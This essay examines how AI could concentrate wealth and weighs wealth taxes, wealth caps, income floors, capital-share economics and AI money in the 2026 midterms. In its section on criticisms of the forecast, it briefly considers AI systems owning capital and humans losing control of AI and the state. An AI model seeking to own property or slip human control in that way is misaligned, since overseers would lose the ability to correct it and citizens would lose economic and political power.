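# Limiting AI fortunes and guaranteeing a floor: wealth taxes, wealth caps and citizens' economic agency

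## Floors, ceilings and why AI raises the question

Floors and ceilings are rules about how a society distributes income and wealth. A floor guarantees every person a minimum of income, services or capital, such as a monthly cash payment (a universal basic income), free health care or a stake in an investment fund at birth. A ceiling limits how large the biggest fortunes become. A mild one is a yearly tax of 2% on wealth above $50 million. It takes $19 million from someone who owns $1 billion, and the fortune still grows if it earns 7% a year. The strictest ceiling is a wealth cap. With a cap of $1 billion, someone who owns $3 billion would have to give up $2 billion.

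People argued about floors and ceilings long before language models existed. AI has revived the argument because most people get their income by working, and when a machine does the work instead, the earnings go to whoever owns the machine. Nobody knows how far this will go. In his speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) described one future in which a few AI firms and their shareholders take most of the gains, and another in which AI helps the weakest workers most, as it did in an experiment with office tasks. He saw little evidence so far of economy-wide job losses and declined to say which future was more likely.

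### Income, wealth and the capital share

Income is what a person receives over a year, such as wages, interest, dividends, rent and benefits. Wealth is what the person owns at a given moment, minus debts. A young surgeon earning $400,000 a year may have negative wealth because her medical school debt exceeds the value of everything she owns. A retired farmer may live on $30,000 a year and own land worth $2 million.

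Income inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions, and in the United States they recently seem to have done so. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which reports on a large household survey, shows that median family income rose 7% after inflation while mean income fell 6%, so income inequality fell slightly. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of all household wealth. That is the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, according to David Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

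The capital share, the part of national income that goes to people for owning things, connects income to wealth. The labour share is the part that goes to people for working. For example, a bakery might earn $100,000 a year after paying for flour and electricity. If the bakers get $65,000 and the owner of the shop and oven gets $35,000, the labour share is 65% and the capital share is 35%. If the owner then installs an oven that needs no bakers, the whole $100,000 goes to the owner.

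In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, the economist Philip Trammell writes that capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, though he notes a recent figure of 44% for American business outside farming. The larger this share, the more the ownership of capital matters for incomes. Trammell points out that two firms grow most of America's carrots, but this barely affects income inequality because carrots bring in so little of the national income. Capital brings in much more, and would bring in nearly all of it if machines could replace workers throughout the economy. Income would then be distributed roughly as the ownership of capital is.

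### How unequal ownership is now

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and very nearly 1 if one person in a large population has all the income.

Trammell gives a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. So two random Americans differ, on average, by 84% of the mean in income and 150% of the mean in wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

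Neither American figure is very reliable to two decimal places. The income figure depends on what counts as income. For wealth, Trammell first cited 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS that has since gone offline, then replaced it with the lower figure. The shares of wealth and stock that each group of households owns allow a rough check.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of household wealth, second quarter of 2026 (Beren) | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 (Trammell) |
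|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 2.3% | 1% |

If every household within each group owned the same amount, the wealth column would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.75 and the stock column would give 0.9. Both are low estimates, because holdings within the groups are unequal, which can only raise the coefficient. Nobody seems to have measured the coefficient for stock directly, but Trammell infers that it must be well over 0.9, since the richest 1% surely do not hold equal amounts.

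In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock, even counting shares held through funds and retirement accounts. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* that the proportion of families with any stock has since slipped from 58% to 56%, which leaves 44% with none. Among the roughly one-fifth of families who own individual shares directly, the median holding is $30,000 and the mean is $524,300, so a small number of very large portfolios must account for most of the money. The poorest half of households held 1.1% of all shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's official series, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

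This matters more than it used to because stock now makes up more of what Americans own. It reached a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Investment in AI has driven much of the rise in share prices, and the economist Mark Zandi, cited by CBS News, says surging share prices are helping to widen the gap between rich and poor. The poorer half of households have most of their wealth in mortgaged homes, so they gain little from a boom in AI shares and lose little at first in a crash.

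### The fortunes at the top

Zubelli's *Em meio ao boom da IA, número de bilionários no mundo cresce* (2026) reports that the world had more than 3,000 billionaires for the first time in late 2026. The growth came overwhelmingly from technology. About 100 of the 500 richest people in Bloomberg's index made their money in technology, and their combined wealth rose by $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, to $4.6 trillion. This fifth of the list held 36% of its wealth, according to InternetUA's *Технологічні мільярдери заробили рекордні статки на тлі буму штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays the Bloomberg figures. Billionaires from all other industries together lost $62 billion over the same months.

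At the end of November the five largest fortunes, by the Forbes estimates in Kommersant's *Forbes* (2026), were these:

| Owner | Estimated wealth | Main AI-related holding |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $890.4 billion | SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI |
| Jeff Bezos | $377.4 billion | Amazon |
| Larry Page | $244 billion | Alphabet, the parent of Google |
| Sergey Brin | $221 billion | Alphabet |
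| Mark Zuckerberg | $215.5 billion | Meta |

International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's separate estimate for Musk was almost the same, at $891 billion. He had briefly been the first person worth a trillion dollars, after SpaceX merged with xAI and went public in June.

Founders hold large personal stakes in several of the leading AI companies, and the public has only patchy access to the remaining shares. Trammell complained in his essay that an American saving for retirement could not buy a direct stake in xAI while the sultan of Oman could. Savers can buy one now, but any value xAI gained before June went to its existing owners. The public does own some of the industry indirectly, because ordinary funds hold shares in Microsoft and other listed companies that own part of OpenAI. But privately held firms have grown from 8% of American corporate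 capital in 2000 to 19%, by Trammell's figures, and small investors mostly cannot buy into them.

Not all of this wealth comes from AI. Musk also sells cars and launches rockets, and Bezos founded an online retailer. These fortunes are also paper values, a share price multiplied by a number of shares, and they can change sharply. Brin gained more than $10 billion in a day when Alphabet rose about 5%. *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (Martignoni, 2026) reports that the ten richest people lost about $300 billion in October, when investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, leaving them with $2.8 trillion. A tax on such fortunes would have to specify which day's share price to use.

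### Poverty and power

People uneasy about these figures may worry that some have too little to live on, or that a few have so much that they can, in effect, govern everyone else. Curing poverty can leave the problem of power almost untouched, although politicians often speak of "inequality" as though it were a single problem.

In a hypothetical country of one million adults, machines do all the work and one person owns them. The machines are worth $500 billion and earn 10% a year, or $50 billion. The state takes $30 billion of this in tax and pays every adult $30,000, so nobody is poor. If every citizen gives 1% of that income to parties and campaigns, they raise $300 million in all. The owner, who keeps $20 billion of the year's earnings after tax, can match them with 1.5% of it, without touching the $500 billion. If the payment rises to $40,000, again at the owner's expense, citizens give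 $400 million, and the owner can match that with 4% of the remaining $10 billion. The citizens' whole income also depends on a law that the owner has every reason to want repealed. The floor does not prevent the owner from spending this much on politics, though how much influence the spending buys is an empirical question.

Trammell reaches a similar result through economic theory. If growth comes from capital alone, a flat tax on everyone's consumption, paid out in equal sums, provides a floor without discouraging saving. But if large investors earn better returns than small ones, as they tend to, a few people still end up owning all the capital.

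A ceiling has the opposite weakness. If the ten richest people could sell all their shares at the listed price, and the resulting $2.8 trillion were divided among some 340 million Americans, each would receive a single payment of about $8,200. Invested at 5%, that would yield roughly $410 a year, which is welcome but far too little to live on. Confiscating the top ten fortunes would therefore do little to end poverty, and the case for it would have to rest mainly on limiting the power of their owners.

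People with enough money can still lose economic and political agency. Economic agency is a person's practical power to produce, bargain, own, start ventures and refuse terms. A freelance translator has it when she can raise her rates, drop a client who pays late, or hire two colleagues and open an agency. If software did all the translating and she received the same income as a monthly grant, she could live as well as before but would have no work to withhold. Political agency is citizens' power to influence what the state does, for instance by voting out a government or organising a march that makes ministers back down. A rail strike over pension law uses both, because the strikers can put pressure on the state only because the economy needs their work.

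American politicians are already arguing over whether a floor is enough. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democrats in the House of Representatives, has adopted the title of entrepreneur Oliver Libby's book, *Strong Floor No Ceiling*, as a slogan. Libby wants a generous floor, including a universal basic income, and sees no need to curb extreme wealth as long as that floor is in place. The most charitable argument for such views is that great fortunes are worth accepting for the dynamism that makes everyone richer. This argument deserves a serious answer, because a tax that slows growth leaves less money to pay for the floor.

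David Atkins, a Democratic activist, replied in Washington Monthly that AI makes the position untenable. If the technology succeeds, he argues, whoever controls it will have a tool of mass influence, and if it fails, its investors will have wrecked the economy for everyone. His suggestion that progress in AI had plateaued has not held up, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument's weak point is that Atkins names four billionaires with enormous influence over what people read and watch, and largely assumes that this influence amounts to rule. Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, starts from a similar premise, that a handful of billionaires already hold enormous political influence. He argues that AI would probably have done limited harm in the America of the 1950s and 1960s, which had steep taxes and strict antitrust policy. Nobody can test this claim, but if he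 is even partly right, the damage from AI depends a good deal on rules that a legislature can change.

Anyone designing those rules first has to work out how far AI is likely to concentrate wealth, how people use large fortunes to buy political influence, and what citizens lose when nobody needs their work. The designer then has to decide whether to cap fortunes and at what level, what to tax and at what rate, and how to collect a wealth tax. The next step is to set an income floor, decide whether citizens should also receive capital, and find ways to protect the parts of economic agency that income does not cover. Finally, the designer has to get the limits and the floor through a legislature where the people subject to the limits may already have influence, and then keep both in force.

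## Estimating how far AI will concentrate wealth

AI can concentrate wealth by raising the share of national income that goes to capital, and by making ownership of that capital more unequal. If every citizen owned an equal share of the capital, machines could take over every job without making anyone richer than anyone else. Economists have a well-tested theory of the capital share, but much weaker grounds for predicting who will own the capital.

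### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when their relative cost changes. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5% more, it is 0.5. A taxi company has a low elasticity when every car needs a driver, and driverless cars raise it.

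Economists often put this number into a constant-elasticity production function, a formula for how much output (Y) an economy gets from its capital (K) and labour (L):

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity and *a* is a weight for the importance of capital. If competition pays each machine and each worker what they add to output, then:

capital share = aK^ρ / (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)

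Adding capital per worker shrinks the capital share when the elasticity is below 1 (where ρ is negative), raises it when the elasticity is above 1, and leaves it unchanged when the elasticity is exactly 1.

In an economy with a capital share of 35%, capital earns 35/65, or 0.54, for every dollar of wages. Suppose each worker gets ten times as much capital and nothing else changes. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio of capital income to wages falls tenfold to 0.054 and the capital share drops to about 5%. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.70, and the capital share rises to about 63%.

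| Elasticity | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital | Change in output | Change in wages | Change in total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | +46% | +113% | −79% |
| 1 | 35% | +124% | +124% | +124% |
| 2 | 63% | +209% | +76% | +456% |

In the top row, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn 79% less from it. In the bottom row, their income rises much more than wages do, but wages still rise by three-quarters, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling pay. The capital share approaches 100% slowly. At an elasticity of 2, capital must grow a hundredfold for its share to reach 84% and a thousandfold for it to reach 94%.

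### Why accumulation has limited itself so far

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Income inequality can spiral in this way only if the elasticity is above 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but that his account will probably hold in the future.

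They compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another oasis earns more but slightly lowers the price of water. If all the owners keep digging until water is abundant, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income drops and everyone who drinks water gains. Additional capital also becomes less useful when the number of workers doesn't grow with it, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. As capital accumulated, the return on each unit fell and wages rose, which kept capital's share of income from growing unchecked.

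The evidence for this account is good. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the bottleneck. Piketty's main evidence against it was that capital shares dipped in Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when both countries had unusually little capital. An elasticity below 1 implies that the shares should have risen. Heavy regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip, and the economist Matthew Rognlie argued that the dip disappears after corrections for housing, depreciation and prices.

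Full automation would remove the bottleneck. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a world with abundant capital in which machines can make every good and service, or a close enough substitute. An extra robot would no longer need a worker to operate it, and robots could build more robots. Returns could then stay high however much capital people accumulated, and the capital share would approach 100%. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but their pay would be a tiny share of a vast total income.

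Almost all the historical estimates come from machines that needed operators, so they are a poor guide to autonomous machines. They do make it likely that the change, if it comes, will be a break with the past.

### From a high capital share to concentrated wealth

If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to 0.75, the coefficient for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect a larger rise because poorer families hold much of their wealth in homes, which aren't used to make chips, robots or electricity. Company shares, which belong mostly to the rich, are more likely to gain value.

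The table shows roughly how much of the national income would reach the richest 1% and the poorest half of American households as capital income, before any redistribution. Each figure is the capital share multiplied by the group's share of current holdings. For the richest 1%, the lower figure in each range assumes that capital income follows the ownership of all wealth. For the poorest half, the lower figure assumes that it follows the ownership of publicly traded stock.

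| Capital share | Richest 1% receive | Poorest 50% receive |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11–19% of national income | 0.4–0.8% |
| 63% | 20–34% | 0.6–1.4% |
| 100% | 32.5–54% | 1–2.3% |

In the first two rows, people also earn wages. In the last row, half the population has to live on about 1% to 2% of national income, unless the state steps in.

These figures are based on ownership staying as it is now, but Trammell and Patel argue that it would keep getting more unequal. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income, and they can get better returns because a large fund can pay for better managers and invest in deals that are closed to small savers. Suppose an investor earns 7% and reinvests all of it, while a household earns 5% and spends half. After 50 years, the investor's fortune will have grown about 8.6 times as much as the household's savings. When most income came from work, falling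 returns and rising wages kept narrowing the gap between investors and households, but full automation would remove that correction.

Private markets could widen the gap in returns between rich and small investors. A growing part of many firms' value lies in technology that they keep secret, and small investors cannot judge what it is worth. Going public would also become less attractive in a very unequal world, since a firm that can already raise money from the richest investors has little reason to seek everyone else's savings. So far, new founders such as Bezos and Zuckerberg have displaced some old fortunes. If AI systems start the new companies instead, the gains go to the people who already own those systems.

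Inheritance would then matter far more. Today a young person with no family money can save out of wages, and education can be worth more than a bequest. Without wages, a child's position would depend almost entirely on how much the parents owned and how much of it they passed on. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, but a trust that limits what they can spend would prevent that. Poor countries face a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones mainly by combining imported machines with underused workers.

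Economists have documented the gaps in saving and returns among today's rich, but the claim that these gaps would last for generations is a projection. Trammell and Patel concede that AI might narrow them by giving small savers cheap access to better investments, though they doubt that it would close them.

### How much of the forecast survives criticism

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts the direction of the argument but disputes how far it goes. He writes that a rise in capital's share of national income from 30% to 70% would transform society but still leave workers with 30%. The labour share would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grew without bound while the workforce did not.

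Unbounded growth requires that the next machine earn enough to attract investment, however many already exist. Investors want perhaps 3% to 5% a year for postponing consumption. They also need to recover the value the machine loses, and AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps arriving. Albrecht suggests it could lose 30% a year, which would bring the required return to about 33%.

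In this production function, the long-run capital share depends heavily on the return investors require. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2, the capital share starts at 35%, and AI has raised the return on new machines to 40% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, that return falls towards 14% but never below it. If investors require 8%, they keep adding machines indefinitely and the capital share approaches 100%. If they require 33%, they stop once the capital stock has grown by about 87%, and the capital share settles at 42%.

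Albrecht's argument is strong for the next decade or two but weaker for the long run. Hardware becomes obsolete because each new dollar buys a better machine. If that progress continues, the return on new investment keeps rising and eventually passes 33%. If progress stops, machines become obsolete more slowly and the required return falls. Albrecht also notes that scarce land or energy could halt accumulation, but much of the income would then go to the owners of the land and energy, which would do little for workers.

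Workers might keep a larger share because people want some work done by other people. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print by a human than for one by an AI. When the human-made print was one of 500, its price fell sharply, while the price of the AI print did not change. Imas thinks the buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He expects something similar in ordinary jobs. For example, software might do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis while patients pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis.

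Trammell, who took part in the same interview, replied by imagining a medieval Mongolian economist trying to predict the effects of automation. The economist might have expected people to tire of yurts, yogurt and horse transport and spend their extra income on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still earn a negligible share of national income. Where spending goes depends on whether machines keep producing new things that people want. The evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while computing's share of spending has fallen, but by mid-2026 an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier. Imas stressed that nobody has good data on how much people will pay to keep a human involved.

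In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but disputes their unstated assumptions that humans will keep owning the capital, that courts will protect property on any scale, and that people will still control societies in which machines are smarter than they are. If AI systems could own property, he argues, the best investors among them would end up with nearly everything, and the distribution among humans would matter little. He also asks why anyone with a long, healthy life and plenty of money should mind that someone else owns a galaxy, and answers that great wealth can turn into political power, which he considers a good reason to worry.

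Mowshowitz objects that Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour in a world where it has already done so. That is a fair criticism for the distant future, but Albrecht is mostly writing about the years before then, when a legislature could still change course. The objection about control is more serious, because a tax or a citizens' dividend works only while humans can enforce it. Every policy for limiting fortunes therefore assumes that people have kept control of both AI and the state.

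### Three scenarios

Much of this disagreement comes from imagining different kinds of AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) covers these possibilities in one model. In the model, production needs both physical capital, such as buildings, robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Wages depend on whether AI's thinking complements human thinking or replaces it.

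| Scenario | What AI can do | Who receives the income in the long run | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Helps people, who remain necessary | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises, then falls back towards its earlier level |
| Partial automation | Does some essential tasks alone | Workers and owners of physical capital | Rises further and for longer, then falls back |
| Full automation | Does every essential task alone | Almost entirely owners of physical capital | Rises until it matches inequality in capital ownership |

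The recovery under partial automation comes from the tasks that only people can do. Suppose AI can design a house for almost nothing, but only people can wire it. Builders put up more houses, electricians become the bottleneck, and a growing share of the price of each house goes to them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Former architects gain only if they can retrain or find other work that machines cannot do. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise for people who do such essential tasks, while people whose whole job a machine can do would earn no more than the machine costs. They don't say when this would happen, and a recovery that takes 40 years would come too late for many workers.

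In the model, full automation also pushes AI software's share of income towards zero. Firms can copy software onto every available chip, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners collect the income. If this is right, AI rent, the extra profit from owning AI models, would rise sharply and then shrink. But the result requires AI's capacity to grow faster than the hardware. Elsewhere the paper assumes that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case its formula gives software owners a constant share. The model also leaves out monopoly, which could let a firm with the best AI keep charging high prices. The prediction that labour's share falls to almost nothing does not depend on what happens to software's share.

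The paper also covers Mowshowitz's worry about AI systems owning part of the capital. For a country's citizens, this would have the same effect as foreign ownership, because the income would go elsewhere. Inequality among humans might even fall, since they would be sharing a small, stagnant economy beside a booming one.

### The labour share, profits and pay in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the smallest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

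At least nine of the roughly 13 percentage points of decline came before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the business series, which peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. The fall from 53.7% to 52.7% between the first and third quarters of 2026 is quick by comparison, but two quarters are a short time and statisticians often revise these numbers.

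Even the long decline in the labour share is disputed. Imas pointed to research by the economist Atkinson, who found that the share has not fallen under consistent accounting rules. But the research group Epoch AI calculated in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) that official figures miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia is very profitable, so counting that income would probably raise capital's share.

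Profits have grown much faster than pay. Over the year to the third quarter, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%. In nonfarm business, output per hour rose 2.4% while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Part of that gap arises because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts pay for consumer prices and output for the prices businesses charge. Total hours worked rose 0.2%, so the labour share fell because pay lagged behind the value of what workers produced, not because many people stopped working.

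These totals cannot separate AI from other causes. Companies can make large profits from selling chips and data centres before AI replaces any workers. In a November speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr pointed to evidence that AI had added some jobs, but said that it already seemed to be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. A study cited by Growiec and colleagues provides more direct evidence, finding that AI development has lowered the labour share across European regions.

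Automation can also reduce pay without causing much unemployment. American telephone companies gradually automated their operators' work between 1920 and 1940. Imas noted that the operators found other jobs, mostly at lower pay. Such a slow change would barely show up in unemployment figures, and he thinks it could be among the worst outcomes politically, because governments act quickly only when they see an emergency.

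### Indicators of which scenario is under way

Nearly every scenario starts with a falling labour share, so policymakers need other measures to tell the scenarios apart. The most useful ready-made set is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, on which Trammell also works. It tracks 12 signs of the explosive growth that economists expect from full automation, including three of the six tests that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021. It omits Nordhaus's test of the elasticity of substitution because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of it.

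On July 1, 2026, the lab rated two of the 12 as strong evidence of a transformation: the capital share, and the share of software and research in business assets. It rated four as mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation, and the other six as neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

"Strong evidence" here is a weaker claim than it sounds. For each series, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, hold it flat at its 2010 level, and check whether recent values are unusually high by comparison. A series that has kept rising at its old pace can pass this test, and the lab describes the capital share as continuing its historical upward trend. A continued rise is as consistent with the slow changes of the past few decades as with full automation.

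A better test for full automation is the network-adjusted capital share, which is the part of a product's price that ultimately goes to capital across every stage of production, including making the machines. It covers every stage because a factory without workers may still depend on miners, chip engineers and lorry drivers. If the share reached 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without human work. Trammell put it at around 50% for American computers and electronics, and the lab found it was flat or slightly falling.

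| Indicator | AI as a tool | Partial automation | Full automation | Latest American reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Dips, then recovers | Falls for longer, then recovers | Falls towards zero | 52.7%, a record low |
| Pay for work that AI cannot yet do | Rises with productivity | Rises sharply | Stops rising once machines can do that work too | Real hourly pay for all work up 0.7% in a year |
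| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Roughly flat | May rise, but stays below 100% | Approaches 100% | About 50%, flat |
| Productivity growth | Modest rise | Faster for some years | Keeps accelerating | 2.4% a year, against a long-run 2.2% |

These readings look most like AI as a tool or the early stages of partial automation. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is not enough to establish a break from the earlier trend. The second row needs the most careful reading, because robots may take longer to replace manual workers than AI takes to replace office workers. Electricians' pay could therefore soar for years on the way to full automation, and a policymaker who took this as proof that workers would be fine could relax just as full automation was approaching.

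None of the 12 measures tracks who owns the capital. To track ownership, a government would need to publish the top 1%'s share of wealth, the gap in returns between large and small investors, the proportion of corporate capital in private firms, and the inherited share of large fortunes. If the capital share rises while small savers earn the same returns as billionaires, broader ownership could achieve much of the redistribution. But if the gap in returns also widens, people who are given a small one-time stake will fall further behind large investors each year.

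## Establishing how large fortunes buy political influence

If AI concentrates wealth, the danger to democracy depends on how much control over government decisions money can buy. Some political scientists estimate this by comparing those decisions with what rich and ordinary citizens want. Others study a single channel of influence, such as campaign donations or ownership of a television station.

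### Whose wishes become law

The best-known comparison is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 on whether the federal government should adopt a particular policy. For each policy, they estimated support among Americans at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded interest groups' positions, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. After accounting for affluent opinion and interest groups, they found that middle-income opinion had almost no effect on adoption. In a reply to critics on Election Law Blog, they wrote that less well-off Americans have "essentially no influence" over what their government does.

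The main difficulty is that the two income groups mostly want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found a correlation of 0.94 between the two groups' opinions. Majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the questions. It is hard to tell from a regression which of two such similar opinions matters, so they looked only at the 185 policies on which the majorities disagreed.

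| Who wanted the policy | Adopted | Not adopted | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich against (78 policies) | 20 | 58 | 26% |
| Rich in favour, middle against (107 policies) | 40 | 67 | 37% |

When the rich and the middle class disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. But Congress rejects most proposals whoever wants them, so adoption rates are a fairer comparison. Changes the rich wanted were adopted at a rate 11 percentage points higher than changes the middle class wanted, a difference that is of borderline statistical significance and well short of domination. Over 22 years, the rich won 15 conservative changes against the wishes of the middle class, but also eight liberal ones, including access to an abortion pill.

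Enns argues in *Reconsidering the Middle* that middle-income people fairly often get the policies they favour because their preferences overlap with those of the rich. Gilens replies that this happens too seldom to satisfy them. Both find "democracy by coincidence" troubling because it protects ordinary people only while the rich happen to agree with them. AI could end that agreement if the rich came to live on capital and everyone else on transfers funded by taxing that capital.

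Another reply, Grossmann and Isaac's *Oligarchy or Class War* (2022), puts the blame on party rather than class. Gilens had tracked all the most influential business groups but only three of the 25 most influential advocacy groups, so Grossmann and Isaac added 26 advocacy and other groups, plus the positions of party leaders. They found that Democratic leaders sided with the middle class more often than with the affluent, while Republican leaders sided with business. On this account, redistribution fails mainly because the parties disagree and the American system makes it hard to pass legislation. That is only partly reassuring for anyone designing a wealth cap, because a system that favours the status quo also favours existing fortunes.

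None of this research covers billionaires. A household at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a pair of well-paid professionals. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, justifiably complains that there are very few data on the richest 1%. In one of the few attempts to fill this gap, Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago and found them much more conservative than the public on taxes and social programmes.

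The design also cannot show that money caused policy to match affluent people's views. Grossmann and Isaac point out that affluent people may hear politicians' views first and adopt them, in which case politicians are influencing the rich.

### Unequal countries and democratic decline

Comparing countries, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) found in *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, in which elected leaders weaken courts, elections and the press. This held whether they measured inequality by income or by wealth, and even rich, long-established democracies were at risk if they were very unequal.

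A study like this can adjust for national income or the age of a democracy, but it cannot rule out that some unmeasured weakness causes both inequality and bad government. It also doesn't show that rich people buy political influence. Inequality may instead breed resentment and polarisation, which an ambitious leader can exploit, often by campaigning against the elite. If democracies erode this way, a generous guaranteed minimum might protect them as much as a cap on wealth would.

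### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

The AI industry spent little on election campaigns until recently. For the 2026 congressional elections, its super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. About $50 million of the AI industry's money helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The cryptocurrency industry spent another $170.5 million, mostly for Republicans.

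The AI money came mainly from two rival networks. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describe the networks' donors and aims.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under a single national standard | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions more to a linked nonprofit but barred it from using them on elections |
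| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who lost | About $15 million for Bores |
| Some general-election results | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and Montana's 1st District; won Florida's 25th | Lost Florida's 25th and Alabama's 2nd; won the Nebraska Senate race and Colorado's 8th |

Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. Micah Lasher, who beat him in the primary, also campaigned on AI safety, which limits what Leading the Future can claim from keeping Bores out of Congress. After that primary the networks pulled back. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

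In the largest exception, two groups, one of them Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham in South Carolina, and her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements attacking the technology industry or promising to hold it to account, against two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running on the issue, but the change is too large for its bias to explain.

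Elon Musk, the biggest single donor, also lost. He spent more than $200 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026), and Paxton lost by about ten points. Musk's political giving over the whole cycle was roughly $450 million, or about 0.05% of his fortune, the same proportion as $100 for a household worth $200,000. A donor who spends so small a share of his wealth can afford to lose and try again at every election.

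Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A run of expensive defeats also does not prove that the spending had no effect, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere in November and donors spend heavily on races where their candidate is in trouble.

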